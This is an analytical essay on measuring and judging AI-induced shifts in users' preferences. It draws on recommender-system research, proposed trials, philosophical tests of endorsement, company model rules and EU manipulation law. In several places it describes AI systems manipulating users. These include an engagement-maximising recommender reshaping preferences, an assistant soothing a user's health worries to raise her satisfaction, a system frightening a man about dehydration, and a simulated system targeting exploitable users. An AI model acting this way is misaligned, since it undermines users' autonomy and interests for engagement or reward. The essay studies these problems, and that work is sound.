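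The same may not be true of assistants. The margarine and juice brands had been on sale for years, so most households had little left to learn about them, whereas a new user of an assistant has a lot to learn. The bonus also may not be a change in taste. Dubé and colleagues note that psychological resistance to switching would produce the same purchases, and that resistance could come from habit. In their model, the bonus also depends only on the last brand bought, so it can't describe a taste that builds up over months.

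The discount test is still worth copying. An investigator could offer randomly chosen people a free month with a rival assistant, then see how many stay when both cost the same again. If more stay than would have switched without the offer, the free month affected their choice, though the investigator would still have to find out why.

### Records that start too late

Purchase records rarely go back to a household's first purchase. If a household buys one brand of margarine on the first recorded trip, researchers can't tell whether it was already loyal to a brand. Simonov, Dubé and colleagues (2019), in *State-Dependent Demand Estimation with Initial Conditions Correction*, went back to the margarine data from the 1990s and estimated the loyalty bonus under different assumptions:

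| Assumption about loyalty when the records begin | Estimated bonus | Odds of buying the same brand again, rather than a given rival |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody was loyal yet | 0.67 | 1.9 times as high |
| Each household's loyalty was unrelated to its tastes | 3.10 | 22 times as high |
| Each household's loyalty partly reflected its tastes | 1.14 | 3.1 times as high |

The first assumption makes the estimated bonus too small, because the model attributes some existing loyalty to taste. The second makes it too large. A household that likes a brand tends to be loyal to it when the records begin and to keep buying it afterwards, and the model attributes that steady taste to loyalty. These errors persist in long records. In simulations with 30 shopping trips per household and a true bonus of 1, the first two assumptions gave estimates of 0.76 and 3.04.

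Simonov and colleagues suggest using the two wrong answers as rough lower and upper limits. In their simulations, this worked when past purchases made people more likely to repeat a choice, but failed when past purchases made them much less likely to repeat it. The limits might therefore fail for users who get tired of praise.

The corrected estimate assumes that the pattern of loyalty in the market is stable. This is plausible for margarine but not for assistants, whose users and models are still changing quickly. A randomised trial doesn't require this assumption.

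Investigators can also ask people what they prefer. *Disentangling Preferences and Learning in Brand Choice Models* combined a survey of shoppers' preferences with records of their purchases. Without the survey answers, the model "vastly overstated" how much people were learning. This could happen, for example, if a household tries several brands on discount before returning to its longtime favourite, and a model without data on that earlier preference counts the return as learning. Someone studying an assistant's logs could make the same mistake about users who settle into a style they have always preferred, so even a log study should include a survey on the first day.

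### Predicting shifts from logs

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* tries to predict how a recommender would change people's preferences before a company releases it. The method has four steps:

1. Collect logs of the items each user saw and the ones she chose.
2. Train a neural network to estimate her current preferences from that history. Nobody can observe the preferences directly, so training rewards estimates that correctly predict her next choice.
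3. Let the new recommender pick a list of items, simulate her choice from it, add this to her history, and estimate her preferences again.
4. Repeat step 3 to simulate many possible futures, and average them.

A second network infers the user's original preferences from her later choices, to estimate how those preferences would have developed with a different recommender from the start.

The researchers tested the method on simulated users, whose true preferences they knew. They trained the network on 7,500 histories of ten choices each. It estimated current preferences almost as well as a calculation that used the exact rules by which the users changed. It also predicted fairly well how preferences would develop if a recommender picked items at random.

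It did worse with a recommender trained to maximise long-term engagement, which strongly shifted the users' preferences. The researchers scored this recommender by how much users valued the items they chose, according to three sets of preferences:

| Preferences used for scoring | True score | Score estimated by the network |
|---|---|---|
| Users' preferences at the time | 7.49 | 5.58 |
| Their original preferences | −0.08 | 1.28 |
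| The preferences they would have had with random items | −1.09 | 2.05 |

The paper measures how far preferences have shifted by the drop from the first row to the others. Measured against users' original preferences, the true drop is 7.57 and the estimated drop is 4.30, so the network's estimate was over 40% too low. Against random items, it was almost 60% too low. The network still correctly ranked this recommender below one trained to avoid such shifts. The method may therefore be better at comparing systems than at measuring how much each one changes people.

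A bigger obstacle is that the researchers had to assume they knew how preferences lead to choices. For two items that appear equally often, their formula is:

odds of choosing the first item = *e* to the power of *β* × (value of first − value of second)

Here *β* is how consistently the user picks the item she values more. Suppose a user chooses between an encouraging reply and a frank one, and the share of encouraging choices rises from 73% to 88% over six months. Her preferences may have changed, with the difference in value between the replies growing from 1 to 2 while *β* stayed at 1. User learning would explain the rise equally well, with the difference staying at 1 and *β* growing from 1 to 2 because she got better at recognising the kind of reply she has always wanted. More choices of this kind can't separate the two explanations, since her choices depend only on the product of *β*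 and the difference.

The researchers also tried the method with a partly wrong formula, and it still performed reasonably well. A wrong formula usually made the predicted choices less accurate, which could alert an investigator to a problem. But this check wouldn't help with the two explanations in the example, because they predict exactly the same choices. The researchers acknowledge that different preferences can produce the same choices.

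Assistants pose a further difficulty because they usually give one reply rather than a list. The closest thing to a list in their logs is the pair of replies that ChatGPT sometimes shows users to choose between.

### A trial with a tutorial

Since logs can't separate skill from taste, an investigator can change people's skills and knowledge directly and see how much of the difference between the groups disappears. In an invented trial, an investigator:

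1. surveys people's preferences, then randomly gives them a pleasing or a neutral assistant for six months;
2. randomly selects half of each group for a tutorial, which lets them practise writing requests and gives accurate information about what the test assistant can do and how often it is wrong, while the other half get an equally long lesson on something unrelated;
3. gives everyone the same new assistant for a month, with no saved notes;
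4. asks everyone to rate a random selection of the replies they get.

| | Pleasing assistant for six months | Neutral assistant for six months | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated lesson | 70% approval | 65% approval | 5 points |
| Tutorial | 71% approval | 69% approval | 2 points |

The tutorial closes 3 points of the 5-point gap between the groups, so differences in what people knew and could do account for at least 3 points. Learning could account for more, because the tutorial may not have taught everything that separates the groups. Changed preferences, rating standards and other causes together account for at most 2 points.

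This conclusion depends on the tutorial not changing people's tastes. If the teacher keeps praising frank replies, people who had the pleasing assistant may come to want less encouragement, and that change in taste would shrink the gap. The investigator can check for this by giving the tutorial to people who have used neither assistant and seeing whether it changes their choices between saved replies that differ only in tone.

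The result also depends on which group benefits from whatever the tutorial leaves out. Suppose people who had the neutral assistant still know a trick that gets them better replies and adds 1 point to their approval. Without that trick, the remaining gap would be 3 points instead of 2, so other changes account for 3 of the original 5 points and learning for only 2. A test of practical skill at the end of the tutorial would show whether either group is still ahead.

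Even with identical assistants, the groups may ask for different things. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) gives an invented example of two models that help people write emails. One writes better drafts, so its users trust it with harder emails. It is at least as good as the other model at both routine and difficult emails, yet its overall success rate is 81%, against 87% for the other. Similarly, people who used a pleasing assistant may bring more personal problems to the new one, and approve of more or fewer of its replies for that reason. The investigator should therefore also have both groups rate replies to the same set of requests.

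The trial needs many people because it compares one gap with another. If people's approval rates have a standard deviation of 20 points, detecting the 3-point change in the gap with 80% probability takes about 1,400 people in each of the four groups. Adjusting for approval rates from before the trial would reduce this to about 700 per group, if they have a correlation of 0.7 with the later rates. With 1,400 per group and no adjustment, the 95% confidence interval for the 3-point change runs from about 1 to 5 points. Detecting the remaining 2-point gap would take slightly larger groups.

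### Finding the source of the remaining gap

Further tests on the same people can narrow down what is behind the last 2 points. The table shows what each explanation predicts if it is the only one at work:

| What changed over the six months | Gap after a complete tutorial | Choices between saved replies | Gap with an unfamiliar assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill with assistants | Disappears | Same in both groups | Shrinks if the skill doesn't carry over |
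| Beliefs about the test assistant | Disappears | Same, if people don't know the source | Disappears |
| Rating standards | Remains | Same, though ratings differ | Remains |
| Taste for encouragement | Remains | Differ | Remains if the assistant is encouraging |

The saved replies come from an anchor set that everyone also judged before the trial. Different choices point to a change in taste only if both groups have the same beliefs about what encouragement achieves.

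For the last column, the investigator could let everyone try two unfamiliar assistants, one warm and one businesslike, without naming the companies behind them. If people in the first group have a taste for encouragement, they should lean towards the warm one more than the second group does. If the two groups like both new assistants equally, the earlier gap probably had more to do with the particular assistant in the test period.

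Repeating these tests after a month without any assistant would show how long the differences last. The break gives people time to get over the switch between assistants and weakens the habit of opening one. But skills and tastes can also fade, so a difference that disappears during the break doesn't prove that preferences never changed. A temporary change, such as a taste for encouragement that lasts three weeks, still counts as a preference shift.

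### What stays unidentified

A tutorial cannot change some beliefs. A user may choose encouraging comments because she thinks they will make her a better writer over the next ten years. If nobody knows whether they will, the investigator has no accurate information to give her. In other cases, the investigator may give her accurate information that she doesn't believe. Either way, the effect of her belief remains in the 2 points and looks like a preference.

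Learning can also change tastes. Someone who learns that frank comments improve her drafts may put up with them at first and later come to enjoy them. The tutorial might start the same process, in which case the 3 points and the 2 can't be clearly separated. The investigator could limit this problem by testing people immediately after the tutorial, before new tastes form, but they would then have less time to use what they learned.

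The hardest case is a user who discovers what she wanted all along. Someone who has never had a patient, encouraging listener may not know how much she would like one. After six months with a pleasing assistant, she chooses encouragement because she now knows what it is like, and her choices look the same as those of someone whose tastes have changed. A tutorial can't provide that experience, but the investigator could give some users of the neutral assistant a week with the pleasing one before the final tests. If their choices then match those of the six-month users, the longer exposure added little, but the week might have either revealed a taste or created one.

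## Judging whether a measured shift is acceptable

A trial can show that an assistant changed what its users want without showing whether the change is acceptable. The woman who judges comments on her writing picked 4 encouraging comments out of 10 in January and 8 in July, when she would have picked 5 without AI. In January she might have said that liking praise this much would ruin her as a writer, but by July she may be glad of it. Whether the change is acceptable therefore depends on whether we use her judgment from January or from July.

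An assistant may also have to choose between a user's earlier and later wishes. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who for health reasons asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food. If the developer trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, it may have soothed her worries about her health in the meantime, because that satisfies her more than nagging. Alice is then truly satisfied with an outcome that might have horrified her at the start.

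### Eight ways of choosing the judge

Carroll and colleagues used their model of a person whose preferences can change to compare eight objectives, which are rules for scoring what a system does. They tried each rule on a few invented cases, including Bob and the conspiracy theories, the reluctant poet, and Diana, whose AI trainer can nudge her to exercise.

| Objective | How it scores the system | How it fails |
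|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each step by what the person wants at that step | Converts Bob, whose later approval outweighs his first objection |
| Final reward | Every step by what she wants at the end | Converts Bob even if there is only one step |
| Initial reward | Every step by what she wanted at the start | Locks in bad starting preferences, and pushes the poet into a life he hates |
| Natural shifts reward | Each step by what she would have wanted by then without the system | Still pushes the poet, and gives no credit for helping someone improve on how she would have changed anyway |
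| Constrained real-time reward | As real-time reward, but the system may not alter how her preferences develop | Often allows nothing except inaction |
| Myopic reward | Only the current step, by what she wants now | Serves clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | Every step by one set of preferences that the developer considers correct | Someone has to choose the set, and the system may still push her away from it |
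| ParetoUD | Allows only behaviour that is at least as good as inaction by every set of preferences she could come to have | Often allows nothing except inaction |

Judging a shift by preferences the system can itself create fails people like Bob, and judging it by the user's starting preferences fails people like the poet. Banning influence avoids both problems but rules out most of what a tutor or therapist is meant to do.

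Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, permits influence only if none of the person's possible selves would rather the system had done nothing. Among the options that pass, it picks one that can't be made better for one self without becoming worse for another. But any one self can veto the influence. Natural Bob objects to even one conspiracy theory, so the system must leave him alone, however much the influenced Bob would enjoy conspiracy theories. Diana's tired self vetoes the nudge in the same way.

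Under ParetoUD, the system does nothing in four of the five examples. In the fifth, a man drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for, so the system frightens him about dehydration until he aims for three. Each of his possible selves would rather he drank two units than one, so the plan passes ParetoUD's test, although it works by making him anxious. Carroll and colleagues mark this result as hard to assess.

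Bob's case and Diana's have the same numbers, so a rule based only on the numbers cannot protect him and also nudge her. Anyone who wants both results must also consider something the scores don't measure, such as whether the influence works by misleading people.

The examples prove that each of these eight objectives can fail, but not that every possible objective must. Carroll and colleagues also say that readers may disagree with their labels for good and bad behaviour. They are cautiously optimistic because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count.

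### The poet and the fox

The example of the poet comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), and it counts against letting the earlier person decide. In it, he wants to be a poet even if it won't make him happy. Knowing how the life would feel might not change his mind, and his later self would still have to live with the result.

Another philosopher, Jon Elster, made the classic case against trusting a person's judgment after a shift. The title of his *Sour Grapes* (1983) comes from the fable of a fox that can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster used the term *adaptive preferences* for wants that people unintentionally adjust to what they can get.

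Suppose a man's friends move away and he starts confiding in an assistant. Six months later, he says he prefers it to human company. His contentment may be real, but it's weak evidence that the arrangement suits him, because he might have adapted to having no alternative. An investigator could test this by giving him an easy way to see friends again. If his preference disappears within weeks, he had probably adapted. If he still prefers the assistant after a fair trial of both, his approval deserves more weight.

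Adapting preferences to circumstances isn't always a mistake. A runner with ruined knees may come to love swimming, and few people would say her new preference doesn't count.

### Teachers and friends change people too

A common reply to these concerns is that schools, friends and books also change what people want, and most of us are grateful for it. Kanwal and Tran point out that schools try to make children fairer and more tolerant, and that public health campaigns try to make people want cigarettes less. They think influence from AI is natural and unavoidable, and that the task is to govern it. Carroll and colleagues agree that changing people may be the main value of an educational assistant or a therapy chatbot.

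The comparison with teachers and friends shows that not every shift is wrong, but it doesn't show that a particular shift is fine, because we don't approve of everything teachers and friends do. We object when a teacher wins pupils over by humiliating their rivals, or when a friend flatters someone into lending him money. Parents know that schooling is meant to change their children, and they can complain or move them to another school. The user of an assistant may have no idea that a developer chose its encouraging manner because millions of other people had rewarded it. The comparison therefore gives an investigator some things to check, such as whether users knew about the influence and could refuse it.

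### Comparison with how people would have changed anyway

The simplest practical proposal is to treat a shift as a problem only if users end up wanting something different from what they would have wanted without the assistant. A randomised trial can estimate this difference, and the proposal avoids blaming the assistant for changes that would have happened anyway.

The preferences people would have had without the assistant may be bad ones. Kanwal and Tran accept that a no-intervention baseline is good for limiting manipulation but unsuitable where people's existing preferences involve addiction, discrimination or violence. An assistant that talks someone out of a gambling habit shifts that person's preferences, perhaps greatly, and if this baseline were the only test, the shift would count against the assistant.

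Whether a shift is acceptable can also depend on what the assistant is compared with. If the investigator allows a shift of 2 pairs, the writer's assistant fails when compared with using no AI and passes when compared with a search engine or a neutral assistant.

### Limits on size and speed

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran propose limits on how much a system may shift people's preferences and how fast. They start from the gap at each moment:

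gap at time *t* = distance between expected preferences with the assistant and expected preferences under the comparison

A system is acceptable only if it meets two conditions:

sum of the gaps over the whole period ≤ *B*

gap at every time *t* ≤ *δ*

They describe *B* as a budget for cumulative influence and *δ* as a limit on speed. As written, though, *δ* caps the size of the gap and not how quickly it opens. Suppose two assistants each shift the writer's choices by 3 pairs within six months:

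| | Gap in months 1 to 6 | Sum of gaps | Largest gap | Largest monthly rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual assistant | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3 | 10.5 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Sudden assistant | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 18 | 3 | 3 |

Both assistants pass when *δ* is set at 3. A budget of 12 would stop the assistant with the sudden shift, but only because its gap had lasted longer. An investigator who cares about how fast a shift happens should limit the monthly rise directly.

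The formula also compares expected preferences, so opposite changes in different users can cancel out if the investigator calculates it from group averages. These changes would still count as influence under Carroll and colleagues' definition, which compares the full distribution of possible changes.

A bigger weakness is that a distance measures the size of a change but not its direction. Coming to want franker comments uses up as much of the budget as coming to want flattery. A tight limit would rule out the changes a good teacher brings about, while a loose one would allow small but harmful shifts, such as a slightly greater willingness to skip medication. Kanwal and Tran leave the values of *B* and *δ* open and call them normative as well as empirical choices. They suggest stricter requirements for systems that persist, personalise or have a large influence, which seems right for an assistant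 that someone uses every day.

### Asking people whether they endorse the change

The other proposal is to ask the people concerned. Kanwal and Tran would ask them at the end of the period whether, looking back, they would have preferred some readily available alternative. Carroll and colleagues trace a similar test to L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein, who consider a nudge legitimate if the person judges afterward that it left her better off.

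Users' approval after a shift isn't enough to show that it is acceptable, because a user whose wants have changed may endorse the change and rate the assistant highly for it. For this reason, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposed asking people both before and after the influence, and accepting it only if they approve both times.

An investigator could do this for the writer by asking her in January a question such as "Suppose that in six months you choose encouraging comments more often than now. Would you welcome that?" In July, the investigator would show her both sets of choices, along with the comparison group's, and then ask again. Showing her the record matters because most of the people who donated their chat histories to Cheng and colleagues misremembered which kind of personal request they made most often.

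She may also need some facts corrected. Kanwal and Tran found in earlier research that inaccurate folk theories can shape how students prefer to learn, and that correcting those theories changes the preferences. If the writer welcomes encouragement only because she wrongly believes it has improved her drafts, she may withdraw her approval after seeing an independent assessment of them.

The before-and-after test can also block good influence. Diana doesn't want the nudge while she is tired, so under a simple version of the test she vetoes it. Pettigrew asks instead for a judgement that also gives some weight to what she wanted in the past and will want in future, and on those terms she might approve even while tired. But people are often unsure how they will feel after an experience they have never had. And if an assistant had already changed a user before January, the user's "before" answer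 doesn't show what they wanted before its influence.

A randomised trial can help here because its comparison group shows roughly what the users would have thought in July without the exposure. Suppose 80% of the people who had an encouraging assistant endorse their shift, but only 45% of those who had a neutral one say they would welcome the same shift in themselves. The exposure caused the 35-point difference. Some of it could be legitimate, since people in the first group know what months of encouragement are like. Giving the neutral group a week with the encouraging assistant before they answer would show whether brief experience of it closes the gap. If it doesn't, the investigator should be wary of taking the 80% as evidence that the shift is acceptable.

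### What the companies' rules and EU law cover

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. The October 2025 version added a section called "Respect real-world ties". According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, this section discourages language or behaviour that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. In the *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI also promised not to let people use its models for manipulation or "for undermining human autonomy".

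OpenAI announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it had reorganised its Model Spec around five values in October 2026. One of them is human agency, which *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the old and new versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found them similar in philosophy and practice. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026) that OpenAI has said its current models don't yet fully meet the new version.

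Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) asks Claude not to foster engagement or reliance that isn't in a person's real interest. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection, which is in effect an endorsement test. Claude should also influence people through evidence and sound argument, never by exploiting psychological weaknesses. Because Anthropic generally prefers good judgement to strict rules, the document sets no threshold that a trial could show Claude had crossed. Anthropic uses the document in training but warns that Claude's outputs may not always live up to it.

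Article 5 of the EU AI Act is binding law, and its ban on harmful manipulation took effect in February 2025 (AI Law Wiki, *News EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*, 2026). It prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies when the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The distortion need not be intended. A separate ban, also limited to cases of significant harm, covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation.

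Amendments adopted in July 2026 increased the number of practices the EU AI Act prohibits from eight to ten. *Did the Digital Omnibus delay the EU AI Act?* explains that they rolled back nothing already in force. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the new bans cover sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material, so they don't affect the rules on manipulation.

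A measured shift alone would not prove a breach of any of these rules, though it could supply part of the evidence:

| Rule | What a measured shift could show | What else a breach would need |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI on real-world ties | Users came to rely more on the assistant, or less on other people, than a comparison group | Replies that encouraged this |
| Anthropic on reliance | The assistant increased people's reliance on it | Evidence that they would not endorse this on reflection |
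| EU ban on manipulation | People made decisions they would not otherwise have made | A prohibited technique, impaired judgement and significant harm |
| EU ban on exploiting vulnerability | The effect was larger in a vulnerable group | Exploitation of the vulnerability, distorted behaviour and significant harm |

OpenAI's rule on isolation and reliance is the easiest to test. The three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues has roughly the right design, since it compared where users of sycophantic and neutral assistants wanted to turn for advice. But the researchers set the assistants' behaviour themselves, so the result isn't evidence against any company's product. Testing a product against the rule would require the same comparison using an assistant as its developer released it.

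The EU's ban on manipulation is hard to apply to a gradual change in taste. A trial can show that the assistant changed people's choices, which is often the hardest fact to prove for a single user. But a growing fondness for encouragement is unlikely to count as significant harm, and a warm tone isn't obviously a deceptive technique. The ban on exploiting vulnerability may be more relevant to systems like the one simulated by Williams and colleagues, which targeted the few users it could exploit. Investigators would need to report results for vulnerable groups separately to detect such targeting.

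### Questions to settle before seeing the data

The same results can lead to opposite judgments, depending on the comparison used and whose approval counts. Investigators should therefore publish their answers to the following questions before the trial begins.

The plan should state how large a shift would be too large, and compared with what. In the writer's case, the limit might be one pair out of ten compared with a neutral assistant. The investigator should call the assistant acceptable on this count only if the whole confidence interval lies below the limit. Otherwise, almost any assistant could pass if the trial were too small to detect a difference. The plan should also name the groups that need their own limits, such as teenagers or people in a crisis.

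One consideration is how much of the shift people should be able to undo. The investigator could measure what remains a month after users stop using the assistant, and again after they have had easy access to the alternatives. A lasting change isn't necessarily worse, since a good education is supposed to last. Kanwal and Tran argue that when a system is unsure what someone wants, it should keep that person's options open. This suggests that changes should be easier to reverse when their value is in doubt.

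The plan should specify whose endorsement counts and how much is enough, since 80% approval among a million users still leaves 200,000 who are not happy with the change. It should also specify whether it requires approval before the exposure, after it or both, what users will learn before they answer, and what happens if most approve but some strongly object.

Whether a shift is acceptable depends partly on who gains from it. In the writer's case, the investigator could ask editors to judge her drafts without knowing which assistant she used, and record how much more she uses and pays for the service. If her writing improves, the company's extra income is no reason to object. If she pays more and her drafts are no better, the company should have to show what else she got out of it. Her own satisfaction can't be the only evidence, because the assistant may have changed what satisfies her.
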